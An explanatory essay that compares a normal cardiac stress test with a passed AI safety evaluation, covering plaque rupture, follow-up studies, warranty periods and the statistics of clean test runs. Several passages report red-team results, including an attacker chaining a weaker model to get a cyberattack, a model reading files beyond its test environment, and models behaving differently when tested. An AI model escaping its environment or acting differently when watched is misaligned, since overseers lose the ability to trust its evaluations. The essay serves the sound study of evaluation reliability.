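# What a Passed Safety Evaluation Says About Later Behaviour: The Comparison with a Normal Cardiac Stress Test

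## What a stress test and a safety evaluation each record

In a cardiac stress test, doctors make a patient's heart work hard, through exercise or a drug, and look for signs that too little blood is reaching the heart muscle. A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model does, or can do, specified harmful or unwanted things. Each takes place at one point in time, but people keep relying on the result afterwards. Cardiologists know well that this reliance can be misplaced. Harvard Health's *Cardiac exercise stress testing* recounts the "proverbial tale" of a man who does very well on a stress test and has a heart attack a week later.

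The man is a stock figure, not a documented patient, but his story is medically sound. Deepak Bhatt, a Harvard cardiologist, told Fox News that a heart attack is possible even a few days after a normal test. Harvard Health's *How could I have a heart attack after a normal exercise test?* (2010) answers a reader who had a normal scan in the autumn and a heart attack in the spring. According to the column, the scan was probably correct. The most likely cause was a plaque, a fatty deposit in the artery wall, that was too small to restrict blood flow or show on the scan. When the plaque tore, which doctors call plaque rupture, a clot formed and blocked the artery.

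AI models raise a similar problem. A developer tests a model before release, and may then train it further or use it in settings the tests did not cover. The question is whether the earlier pass supports any claim about the model's behaviour after that training or in those settings.

### What a stress test detects

In the common form of the test, the patient walks on a treadmill that makes the heart work progressively harder. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, while staff monitor the patient's blood pressure and watch for chest discomfort or fatigue. Patients who cannot exercise receive a drug that produces similar conditions. Some versions also take images of the heart. Stress echocardiography uses ultrasound to show how the heart's walls move, and a nuclear scan shows how much blood reaches each part of the muscle.

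All these readings help show whether the blood supply can rise with demand. A healthy heart can raise its blood flow to three to five times the resting level, according to Feldheim's American Medical Association article, *What doctors want patients to know about cardiac stress tests*. *Regadenoson Stress Testing*, a review of one of the drugs, calls this spare capacity coronary flow reserve. A narrowed artery may still carry enough blood for a heart at rest, so doctors have to stress the heart to reveal the shortage.

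*The clinical use of stress echocardiography in ischemic heart disease* describes a fixed order in which the signs of a shortage of blood to the heart muscle appear. Blood flow first becomes uneven across the thickness of the heart wall. The muscle's metabolism changes next, and then the affected part of the wall moves less well. Mayo Clinic's *Chest pain despite normal stress test* explains that this part pumps less vigorously than the muscle around it. The ECG changes only after this, and pain comes last. A scan of blood flow can therefore detect a shortage that an ECG alone would miss.

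According to Harvard Health, a stress test detects arteries narrowed by 70% or more. Geometry helps explain this threshold. Cardiologists usually measure narrowing as lost diameter, so a 70% narrowing leaves 30% of the artery's width but only about 9% of its cross-section. A 40% narrowing leaves 36% of the cross-section, which usually lets enough blood through, even at full effort, for every reading to look normal. The threshold isn't sharp, and some studies of the test's accuracy count narrowings above 50%. Because the test measures obstruction, it can miss deposits that obstruct very little, and many heart attacks begin with such a deposit.

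### What a safety evaluation consists of

An evaluator of an AI model starts from a checkpoint, the saved weights of the model at one moment in its training. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. One training run produces many checkpoints. The *System Card* (2026) from the developer Anthropic calls them "snapshots". Anthropic published this test report in September with two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Most of its results come from the final snapshot.

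The evaluator then gives the model a set of prompts or tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, scores each attempt. If the evaluation is meant to end in a verdict, the evaluator must also set a limit on failures in advance. The model passes if the evaluation finds no failures, or fewer than the limit.

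Users interact with a deployed system rather than a bare checkpoint. That system includes the model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, filters, memory and hosting. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the November successors in the same way. These surroundings can change a model's behaviour considerably. When Anthropic sent the 5.1 model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, 94.67% of its responses were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% were harmless with a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's own chat site. Failures fell from about 5.3 per hundred requests to about 0.5, with no change to the weights. Both figures exclude the additional filters Anthropic runs in production, so neither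 describes the complete deployed system.

Evaluators test for different things, and it is easy to mistake a pass on one kind of test for a pass on another. Some tests measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". The condition matters because a model that refuses a task can appear unable to do it. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, so those scores are not from the exact model on sale. One test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. Anthropic's lower threshold for concern was success for all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded for one. This is a pass by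 the definition above, though not a very informative one. Anthropic doubts that the automatic scoring tracks real-world success and intends to drop the test.

Other tests concern what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the word "propensities" for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when prompted. A test of coding skill would not show whether the system writes such code unprompted. To look for tendencies, Anthropic had other AI models run about 4,100 sessions that put the new model in simulated situations, including opportunities to deceive a user or get round a required approval. A judge model scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, so a good result means that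 the new model did no worse than its predecessors, not that it stayed under a fixed limit.

The remaining tests check whether safeguards hold. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes these from capability tests by timing. Evaluators measure capabilities before the developer adds guardrails and test safeguards afterwards. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The attacker extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

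### A finding and a forecast

A finding describes the state of a heart or a model at the time of the test, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen later. People confuse the two in everyday talk about test results, and so do some careful people. Dongbo Yu, the cardiologist Feldheim interviews, describes a finding when he explains that the test shows whether a patient's symptoms point to heart disease that is "immediate" and "significant". He makes a forecast when he adds that patients with a normal result have no increased risk in the near future, and that a good test result can remain valid for a few years.

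The forecast may well be correct, but it cannot come from the treadmill alone. It needs records of what happened to earlier patients after the same result, and cardiologists have many such records. Even the finding is less than certain. Bhatt's view is that a stress test moves the probability of coronary disease up or down and can neither establish the disease nor rule it out. (A table in the same Harvard Health article is blunter, and equates a normal result with having no significant disease.)

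The 99.53% in Anthropic's document is also a finding, and it holds for one snapshot with one draft of a system prompt and one collection of requests. "Fable 5.1 will turn down harmful requests next month" is a forecast, which depends on the further premise that next month's requests and system will resemble those in the test. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that many evaluations measure proxies for a risk. Evaluators don't carry out a biological attack to learn whether a model would help with one, so they measure something related, such as whether the model supplies relevant information.

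Software teams already assume that some test results can go out of date. Anthropic's engineers recommend that once an AI agent handles a set of tasks well, its developers keep running those tasks continuously to catch any decline. Repeating the tasks makes sense only if an earlier result doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave later.

### Four ways a failure can follow a pass

If a model passes a safety evaluation in January and does something harmful in March, there are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

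The failure may have been present in January and missed by chance. The cardiac counterpart is a severe narrowing that the stress test should have found. *Ischemic Heart Disease*, a review of imaging methods, reports that stress echocardiography has a sensitivity of 77% when doctors check it against a measurement inside the artery, so about 23 of every 100 patients with a narrowing that limits flow receive a normal result. *What role for cardiac imaging in chronic coronary syndromes* gives a higher sensitivity, 85–95%, for narrowings above 50%. Some of these misses have causes other than chance, such as poor images in larger patients. A safety evaluation can miss a fault by chance because the same AI model can respond differently to the same input. Anthropic's engineers calculate that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times running in about 42% of cases, so a fault that appears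 in one attempt out of four has about a 42% chance of staying hidden through three attempts. Rarer faults take far more attempts to detect. An outside partner saw Fable 5.1 read files beyond the boundary of its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same.

The failure may also have been present but of a kind that nobody tested for. Harvard Health's *The problem with plaque* notes that many people with normal stress tests have deposits too small to register, and that these can lead to a heart attack or death. The man in the tale mainly fits this case, since his plaque was already there when he stepped onto the treadmill, although it had not yet torn. Anthropic publishes a list of comparable gaps in its simulated sessions, which have thin coverage of very long tasks, work alongside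 other AI agents and languages other than English. Running more sessions of the same sort would make a chance miss less likely but would not close these gaps.

A third possibility is that further training changed the model after the evaluation. Further training here means any change to the weights, including fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on selected examples) and learning during use. The fault may then be new, in which case even a perfect evaluation at the time would not have found it. Similarly, coronary disease can develop or worsen after a normal stress test. Yu warns that people who smoke, or who have uncontrolled blood pressure, cholesterol or diabetes, can still have a normal result and need to keep managing those risks.

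Finally, a model's situation may change while its weights stay the same. When an older, inactive man takes up vigorous exercise, his arteries are the same as last week, but he is about to demand more of them, and guidelines allow his doctor to consider a stress test for that reason. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to repeat safeguard tests after they fine-tune a model, add a tool to it or build it into a larger system. In one small example, Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to obtain working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 and never succeeded with that model alone. In four sessions the testers did get one by adding a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps and used material that Fable 5.1 had produced in answer to permitted requests. Moving from testing to release also changes the situation, and some models can tell the two apart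 and alter their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

The four can look identical to a user. Someone who receives a dangerous answer in March usually cannot tell whether the developer has changed the weights or the system prompt, or whether the model would have given the same answer in January to anyone who asked.

People who ignore these differences tend towards one of two extreme readings of a pass. One is that the system is safe because it passed, which treats a finding as a forecast and assumes that none of the four explanations will ever be needed. Yu sees a version of this in patients who stop looking after their hearts after a normal test, and he calls the message they take from it "complacent and dangerous". The opposite reading is that a pass is no evidence of what happens later. Its defenders can cite the heart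 attack a week later, the ease with which a developer can alter a model overnight, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* summarises it, the report makes the milder claim that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

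## Heart attacks after a normal stress test

The man in the proverbial tale has real counterparts. Mattu (2008), in *AMI after negative stress test*, told emergency doctors about a patient who had a large heart attack the day after a normal test with dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder. This case shows that a heart attack can soon follow a normal test. Researchers have followed thousands of people for years to learn how often this happens, and their results are much more reassuring than the story.

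### How a plaque ruptures

The kind of plaque that ruptures has a core of fat and dead cells inside the artery wall, and a cap of fibrous tissue that separates the core from the blood. *Management of Coronary Vulnerable Plaques* (Rigattieri, Redivo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cap weakens. Inflammatory cells move into it, it loses muscle cells and supporting tissue, and it thins to less than 65 micrometres, roughly the width of a human hair. Eventually it may tear all the way through. *Determining the Significance of Coronary Plaque Lesions* explains that the contents of the core then make the blood clot on contact. If the clot blocks the artery, the heart muscle beyond it loses its blood supply and starts to die.

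Rigattieri and colleagues attribute 55–60% of clots to plaque rupture and 30–35% to erosion, in which the surface of a plaque wears away without a tear in the cap. Most of the rest form on lumps of calcium that push through the surface. *Plaques Do Not Act Alone* (Sgreva, Alsubai and colleagues, 2025) puts the share from rupture higher, at 70%.

A stress test can miss a large plaque because the plaque may grow outwards. The artery wall bulges to make room, and the channel in the middle stays almost as wide as before. Kakizaki, Biccirè and colleagues (2026), in *Silent plaque ruptures in non-obstructive lesions of non–infarct-related arteries*, measured this from inside the arteries of 336 patients who had just had a heart attack, examining only arteries that had not caused the attack. Where a plaque had ruptured, the whole vessel averaged 20.5 square millimetres in cross-section, compared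 with 15.7 where the plaque was intact. The open channel at its narrowest was nearly the same in both groups, at 5.5 and 5.7 square millimetres. A stress test responds to the width of the channel, so it cannot show how thick the surrounding wall is.

The ruptured plaques narrowed their arteries by an average of 34.5% of the diameter, about half the 70% at which a stress test begins to detect a narrowing. In *Relation between quantitative coronary CTA and myocardial ischemia*, six of 67 narrowings below 50% caused a shortage of blood under stress, as did nine of 51 between 50% and 70%, and 16 of 28 above 70%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that even a severe narrowing quite often leaves the blood supply adequate.

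Many plaque ruptures also heal without causing a heart attack. Kakizaki and colleagues found ruptures that had caused no noticeable shortage of blood in 40 of their 336 patients (12%). Only about a quarter of the ruptured plaques had a clot on them. A year later, roughly half of the ruptures had healed and ten new ones had appeared, although all the patients were taking high doses of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

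Healing can leave a layer of old clot that narrows the artery further. Rigattieri and colleagues report such layers in 29% of the plaques that had just caused an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a sudden worsening of chest pain from poor blood supply). About a third of the layered plaques had several layers, which suggests repeated silent ruptures. A plaque can therefore be small on the day of the test and obstruct the artery months later.

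### How many heart attacks begin at mild narrowings

Cardiologists disagree more than the popular explanation suggests about whether most heart attacks begin at mild narrowings. *Which Coronary Lesions Are More Prone to Cause Acute Myocardial Infarction?* argues that the common belief that most begin at narrowings below 70% rests mostly on old studies, in which doctors looked back at angiograms (X-ray images of the arteries) from long before the attack. A plaque that blocked 40% of the artery on the image might have blocked 80% by the day of the attack. CASS, a five-year follow-up study from 1993, suggested that severe narrowings were much more likely than mild ones to close completely. According to *Invasive and non-invasive assessment of ischaemia in chronic coronary syndromes*, later prospective studies found that most of the plaques responsible for heart attacks were already severe. *Vulnerable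 Plaque, Characteristics, Detection, and Potential Therapies* mentions pathology studies that link plaque rupture to a narrowing of 77%.

The best-known evidence that mild narrowings matter comes from PROSPECT, which Stone, Maehara and colleagues (2011) published as *A prospective natural-history study of coronary atherosclerosis*. The researchers examined all three main coronary arteries in 697 patients just treated for an acute coronary syndrome. Over the next three years, 20.4% had a major cardiac event. In 11.6% of all patients, an event came from a plaque that doctors had left untreated, and these plaques had narrowed the artery by only 32% on average at the start.

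This result calls for some caution because doctors had already treated the narrowings that caused the first emergency, so the plaques that remained were likely to be milder. The researchers also counted a return to hospital with worsening chest pain as a major event, and relatively few of the events were heart attacks.

Both sides could be right, because a severe plaque can be far more dangerous than a mild one while mild plaques still cause most heart attacks by being more common. If a group of patients had ten mild plaques for every severe one, and each severe plaque were five times as likely as a mild one to cause a heart attack, the mild plaques would still cause two thirds of the attacks.

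The long gap between angiogram and heart attack in the old studies is also less of a problem here than in the original dispute. A normal stress test, like an old angiogram, reflects the plaque as it was some time before the attack. If a narrowing grows from 40% to 80% over three years, a normal result at the start was correct but later became out of date. Slow growth can't explain a heart attack the day after the test, however. More likely explanations are that a mild plaque suddenly ruptured or that the test missed a severe narrowing.

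### Predicting which plaques will cause a heart attack

If many heart attacks begin with plaques that don't limit blood flow, doctors might try to directly find the plaques that look likely to rupture, which researchers call "vulnerable". In PROSPECT, three features were associated with later events: a plaque that filled at least 70% of the vessel's cross-section, a channel of four square millimetres or less, and a thin cap over a fatty core. The hazard ratio for a thin cap was 3.35, meaning that at any given time, plaques with thin caps caused events at 3.35 times the rate of other plaques.

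A very small risk is still small when tripled. The PROSPECT researchers identified 596 plaques with thin caps, and Rigattieri and colleagues count 26 later events at those sites, or about 4%. Only six heart attacks followed, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Everlasting Quest for the "Vulnerable" Plaque* (2018). Sgreva and colleagues report that even among plaques with all three warning features, 18.2% later caused an event.

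Newer imaging has improved on this only modestly. PROSPECT II used infrared light to measure the fat in 3,629 plaques. About a third of the 898 patients had at least one plaque that was both large and rich in fat, and 13% of those patients had a major event within four years. CLIMA used a finer optical method that can measure the cap itself. A major event followed within a year in 18.9% of cases where a plaque had all four of the study's warning features, compared with 3.0% of the others. But fewer than 4% of plaques had all four features.

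The American College of Cardiology's 2018 commentary argues that the search for individual plaques is largely misguided. It reviews a study of 630 people with type 2 diabetes and no heart symptoms, 25 of whom had an acute coronary syndrome over about nine years. The most dangerous-looking combination of features identified only one in eight of the plaques thought responsible. The commentary recommends that doctors look for vulnerable patients, judged by their total plaque and general risks. *Cardiovascular computed tomography imaging for coronary artery disease risk* also describes the link between any one vulnerable plaque and a later event as "very weak". Plaques can also change type. Rigattieri and colleagues describe a study in which 75% of thin-capped plaques had become another type, usually one with a thicker cap, when imaged again.

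The American College of Cardiology's *Preventive Coronary Intervention on Stenosis With Functionally Insignificant Vulnerable Plaque* (2024) summarises PREVENT, a trial that tested whether treating such plaques helps. The 1,606 patients had plaques that narrowed an artery by more than half and had at least two warning features but, judging by the pressure on either side, did not limit blood flow. All the patients received medication, and half were also assigned to receive a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. Within two years, 0.4% of the stent group and 3.4% of the others had died of a cardiac cause or had a heart attack, a further procedure or a hospital stay for chest pain related to the affected artery. After seven years, the figures were 6.5% and 9.4%.

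Most of the benefit came from fewer later procedures. Heart attacks of any kind occurred in 1.1% of the stent group and 1.7% of the others within two years, but this difference could be due to chance. Patients and doctors also knew who had a suspicious plaque without a stent, and this could have made them quicker to choose a procedure. Rigattieri and colleagues calculate that doctors would have to treat about 88 patients to prevent one cardiac death or heart attack from the treated artery, and advise against the practice outside trials. Several trials are under way, including INTERCLIMA, which compares treatment based on the appearance of the plaque with treatment based on blood flow in about 1,420 patients, according to DataLookout's *Interventional Strategy for Non-culprit Lesions With Major Vulnerability Criteria at OCT*.

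The patients without stents are the more relevant group for anyone who has had a normal stress test. Researchers had chosen their plaques because they looked dangerous, yet more than 96% of these patients had none of the counted events in two years.

### The EVAREST follow-up

Woodward, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term outcomes after stress echocardiography in real-world practice*, followed 5,503 patients from 32 National Health Service hospitals in the UK. The study, EVAREST, used stress echocardiography, the ultrasound version of the test. The patients' median age was 66, and about a third had already been diagnosed with coronary disease. Local doctors read the scans and decided on treatment as usual. The researchers then used national records to track the patients' outcomes for a median of 829 days, or about two years and three months.

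| Outcome during follow-up | Normal test (4,453 patients) | Positive test (1,050 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 48 (1.1%) | 43 (4.1%) |
| Death from a cardiac cause | 41 (0.9%) | 23 (2.2%) |
| Heart attack or cardiac death | 83 (1.9%) | 61 (5.8%) |
| Death from any cause | 175 (3.9%) | 61 (5.8%) |
| Stent, balloon treatment or bypass surgery | 104 (2.3%) | 262 (25.0%) |

Of the 91 patients who had a heart attack, 48 (53%) had passed the test. The test was still informative, because 81% of all the patients had passed. If the result had carried no information, about 74 of the 91 heart attacks would have happened in that group. Patients with a positive test had heart attacks 3.8 times as often as patients who passed.

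The results seem paradoxical if the two percentages are confused. Of the patients who had heart attacks, 53% had passed the test, whereas 1.1% of the patients who passed went on to have a heart attack. For a patient who has just had a normal result, the 1.1% is the relevant figure. The 53% is higher because more than four times as many people passed as failed, so the group that passed had more heart attacks in total even though each person's risk was lower.

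Edenbrandt, Ohlsson and Trägårdh (2013) found the same pattern in *Prognosis of patients without perfusion defects with and without rest study*. They followed 4,820 people who had nuclear heart scans at a hospital in Malmö, Sweden, for an average of 6.2 years. Of the 414 patients who had a cardiac event, 184 (44%) had started with a normal scan. Patients with normal scans made up 71% of everyone followed.

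Doctors divide the heart wall into segments and count how many move poorly under stress. In EVAREST, the rate of heart attacks also rose with this count. After the researchers adjusted for other risks, patients with one or two such segments had roughly twice the heart attack rate of patients with a normal test, and patients with five or more had about four times the rate.

### The warranty period

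Cardiologists can use records like these to estimate how long a normal result remains predictive. They call this the warranty period, the time after a normal test during which the rate of cardiac events stays below a stated limit.

Schinkel, Boiten and colleagues (2012), in *15-Year outcome after normal exercise 99mTc-sestamibi myocardial perfusion imaging*, trace the idea that a normal scan has a warranty period to a 2003 paper by Hachamovitch and colleagues, whose title includes the question "What is the warranty period of a normal scan?" Other studies had found that fewer than 1% of patients a year had a cardiac event in the first few years after a normal nuclear scan. Hachamovitch and colleagues showed that the risk changes with time and can rise to 2% a year.

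Woodward and colleagues set their limit at 5%, counting heart attacks and cardiac deaths together from the day of the test. They could not simply divide events by patients, because some people had been in the study for years and others for months. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which starts with 100% of patients free of events and lowers that share each time an event occurs. At each step the method multiplies the share by

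1 − d/n,

where d is the number of patients who have an event at that time and n is the number still under observation just before it. If 1,000 patients remain and one has a heart attack, the share falls to 99.9% of its previous value. Patients whose records end early count in n until that point and then drop out of the calculation. The warranty period ends when the share free of events falls below 95%.

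For patients with no known coronary disease, the share did not fall that far, which gives a warranty period of at least five years. For patients with known disease, it crossed the limit after 4.02 years. Both figures are less certain than the size of the study suggests, because three quarters of the participants were followed for 1,434 days (just under four years) or less, so the later part of the calculation depends on a minority.

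The length of the warranty period also depends on the choice of limit. Kelle, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of warranty time for dobutamine stress magnetic resonance imaging*, used an annual rate of 1% instead of a running total. Of their 3,138 patients, those with a normal test had heart attacks or cardiac deaths at a rate of 0.6% a year for the first three years and 1.6% a year for the next three, so the warranty period was three years. The EVAREST patients with known disease had events at about 1.5% a year, so under the 1% limit they would have had no warranty period instead of four years.

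American guidance is more cautious than either study. Woodward and colleagues report that it sets a one-year warranty period for a normal result from any stress test with imaging, after which doctors should disregard the result.

In the longest follow-up, which is also one of the smallest, Schinkel and colleagues tracked 233 Dutch patients for an average of 15.5 years after a normal nuclear scan. Thirteen died of cardiac causes and 18 had a non-fatal heart attack, a combined rate of 0.7% a year. The rate was lowest in the first five years. The researchers call this a favourable outlook, and it probably is for people whose doctors had suspected heart disease. But at a constant 0.7% a year, the running total would pass 5% after about seven years and reach 10% after 15.

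### How much of the reassurance comes from the test

In EVAREST, 1.7% of patients had a heart attack during follow-up, so ignoring test results, the chance of avoiding one was about 98.3%. A normal result raised that chance to 98.9%, and a positive result lowered it to 95.9%. Most of the reassurance after a normal test therefore came from the low overall rate of heart attacks (the base rate).

A likelihood ratio separates the test's contribution from that of the base rate. It divides how often a result occurs in people who later have a heart attack by how often it occurs in everyone else. In EVAREST, 53% of the heart attack patients and 81% of the others had a normal test, which gives a ratio of about 0.65. A normal result therefore reduced the odds of a heart attack by about a third. With the same ratio and a base rate of 10%, a normal result would lower the risk to 6.7%, about six times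 the rate among the EVAREST patients who passed.

Some groups of patients with normal results had higher later event rates than others. In EVAREST, 1.3% of patients with a normal test and no known coronary disease had a heart attack or cardiac death, compared with 3.1% of those with a normal test and known disease. In Malmö, two groups had equally normal scan reports, but their later event rates were 0.56% and 1.42% a year. The rate after an abnormal scan was 2.78%. Doctors had ordered a second scan, taken at rest, only for the group with the 1.42% rate. Edenbrandt and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been more likely to order it when they already thought a patient was at high risk.

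Woodward and colleagues adjusted for other risks, such as age, sex, smoking and diabetes, to isolate the test's contribution. A positive result still predicted a heart attack, with a hazard ratio of 2.71 (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 4.24). The test therefore added information beyond the patient's medical history.

A positive test was not clearly linked to a higher risk of cardiac death. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.20, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 2.12. The result is inconclusive because that range includes both a risk about a third lower after a positive test and a risk about twice as high. There were only 64 cardiac deaths to analyse. For heart attack and cardiac death combined, the hazard ratio was 2.03 for a positive test and 2.04 for diabetes, so diabetes predicted these events about as strongly as a positive test did.

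Treatment complicates all these comparisons. A quarter of the patients with a positive test later had a procedure to improve their blood supply, and many probably received more medication too. If treatment prevented some heart attacks, it narrowed the gap between the two groups, and the test was more informative than the figures suggest. The records did not cover medication, so the researchers could not correct for it.

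The study also has no untested group. Woodward and colleagues conclude that patients with a normal result had no more than the background risk of cardiac events, but comparing them with patients who tested positive can't establish that. Schinkel and colleagues compared their Dutch patients with national statistics and found that event rates appeared lower in the general population. Doctors had sent those patients for a scan because of known or suspected heart disease, and a normal scan did not remove the reasons for their concern.

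### What CT angiography adds

Computed tomography (CT) angiography uses X-rays to show plaque in the artery wall, whether or not it limits blood flow, so it can detect many plaques that a stress test misses. PROMISE, a large trial in patients with chest pain, compared the two approaches. Rigattieri and colleagues report that patients with high-risk plaque on CT had major cardiac events at 2.73 times the rate of other patients. This held after the researchers adjusted for severe narrowing and general risk scores.

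But most people with such plaque had no event. Sgreva and colleagues looked separately at 505 PROMISE patients who had high-risk plaque but no serious obstruction, the people most likely to pass a stress test despite a worrying plaque. Over two years, 4.8% of them had a cardiac event. In SCOT-HEART, a Scottish trial, 4.1% of patients with high-risk plaque had an event over 4.7 years, counting only heart attacks and coronary deaths.

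Knowing more about a patient's plaque does not necessarily prevent heart attacks. The American College of Cardiology's 2018 commentary describes a trial that assigned 900 people with diabetes to either standard care or care guided by CT angiography. After four years, the researchers found no conclusive benefit, partly because events were a quarter as common as expected.

Cardiologists are nevertheless paying more attention to plaque itself. *Beyond Coronary Stenosis* describes a recent Lancet Commission that called for a shift "from ischemia to atheroma", meaning from looking for poor blood supply to looking for disease in the artery wall. Sgreva and colleagues write that total plaque seems to predict events better than the appearance of any one deposit. Under American guidance, a normal CT angiogram has a warranty period of two years, compared with one year for a normal stress test.

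### What doctors do after a normal test

A patient with a normal stress test can still benefit from treatment. According to Harvard Health, finding plaque that does not obstruct the arteries and treating it with medicines and lifestyle changes can reduce the risk of a heart attack. Statins act on plaques throughout the body, including undetected ones. Rigattieri and colleagues report that in randomised trials statins shrank coronary plaques, reduced the fat in them and thickened their caps. Controlling blood pressure and blood sugar, exercising, eating a healthy diet and giving up smoking also lower the risk.

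Patients may miss this care because they passed the test. Woodward and colleagues note that British patients with a normal result are not usually offered an angiogram or medication. They consider their findings reassuring on this point, but still recommend that doctors base preventive treatment on all of a patient's risks.

Doctors also consider another test when a patient's symptoms change or condition worsens, as Schinkel and colleagues advise. The same researchers recommend closer follow-up for people with known coronary disease, and for everyone after five years. New symptoms can matter much sooner. Mattu advises emergency doctors not to be reassured by a recent normal stress test if the patient's account of the symptoms is very worrying.

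## What a clean sample proves about an unchanged model

Cardiologists can follow patients for years after a normal stress test. A developer about to release a new model has no such history and has to estimate from the test results how often the model will fail. The estimate is simplest if the weights, system prompt, tools and kinds of request all stay the same after the test. Any later failure must then come from a fault that the evaluation missed by chance or never looked for.

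### The 3/n bound

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, and an evaluator tests it on n conversations picked at random from those people really have with it. Each has a 1 − p chance of passing, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which that result would have only a 5% chance:

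(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. Medical researchers call it the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug safety staff use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

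After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model with that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the evaluator would need 30,000 clean tests.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 such evaluations would come out clean. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.1% is a different quantity, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

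### How a pass changes the probability of a fault

Suppose 20% of models have a given fault and the other 80% never fail in that way. Let L be the chance that a faulty model passes every test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has the fault after a clean result is

0.2 × L / (0.2 × L + 0.8).

If the fault appears in one of every 1,000 conversations, a faulty model has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing all 3,000 tests, so a clean result lowers the probability of the fault from 20% to about 1.2%. If it appears in one of every 100,000, a faulty model passes all 3,000 tests 97% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 19.5%.

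| How often the fault appears | Chance that a faulty model passes 3,000 tests | Probability of the fault after the pass | Failures per million conversations if the fault is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74.1% | 15.6% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97.0% | 19.5% | 10 |

In this example a sound model always passes, so L is also the likelihood ratio of a pass. A normal stress test in the EVAREST study had a ratio of about 0.65. Compared with that stress test, the 3,000 clean tests are much stronger evidence against the most common fault in the table and much weaker evidence against the rarest.

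Rare faults still matter when a model has many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would appear 5,000 times a week.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses similar arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Kaur compares a model with one that fails half as often and calculates how well a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set of harmful requests, separates the two. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the safer model. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77. Even 100,000 clean tests could not halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate was below about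 1.4 in 100,000. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore support claims about common harms, but Kaur argues that developers need another kind of evidence for very rare ones.

### Even odds of another clean period

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined what a period without failure shows about software in aircraft and other safety-critical systems. They concluded that if we know almost nothing about the software beforehand, t hours without failure give about even odds of another t hours without failure.

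The derivation assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, λ per hour. The chance of no failure in t₀ hours is then e^(−λt₀). To represent an observer with almost no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini gave every possible value of λ equal weight. After t₀ clean hours, Bayes' rule turns those equal weights into the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. The chance of a further t clean hours is e^(−λt) averaged over this density:

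∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. Under the same density, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3/t₀, so for this observer the rule of three does describe how likely the rate is to be low.

If the reasoning used for hours of operation also applies to test conversations, an observer with no prior knowledge who sees 3,000 clean conversations has about even odds that the next 3,000 will be clean, and only about a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and the same observer would need a billion clean hours just to reach even odds of another billion.

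Littlewood and Strigini concede that equal weights are "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But they show that confidence that the system will run far longer than the test would have to come almost entirely from this prior knowledge. In one of their examples, an observer who sees 1,000 clean hours can conclude that the software has even odds of lasting a million hours only if they gave it a chance of almost 46% before the test began.

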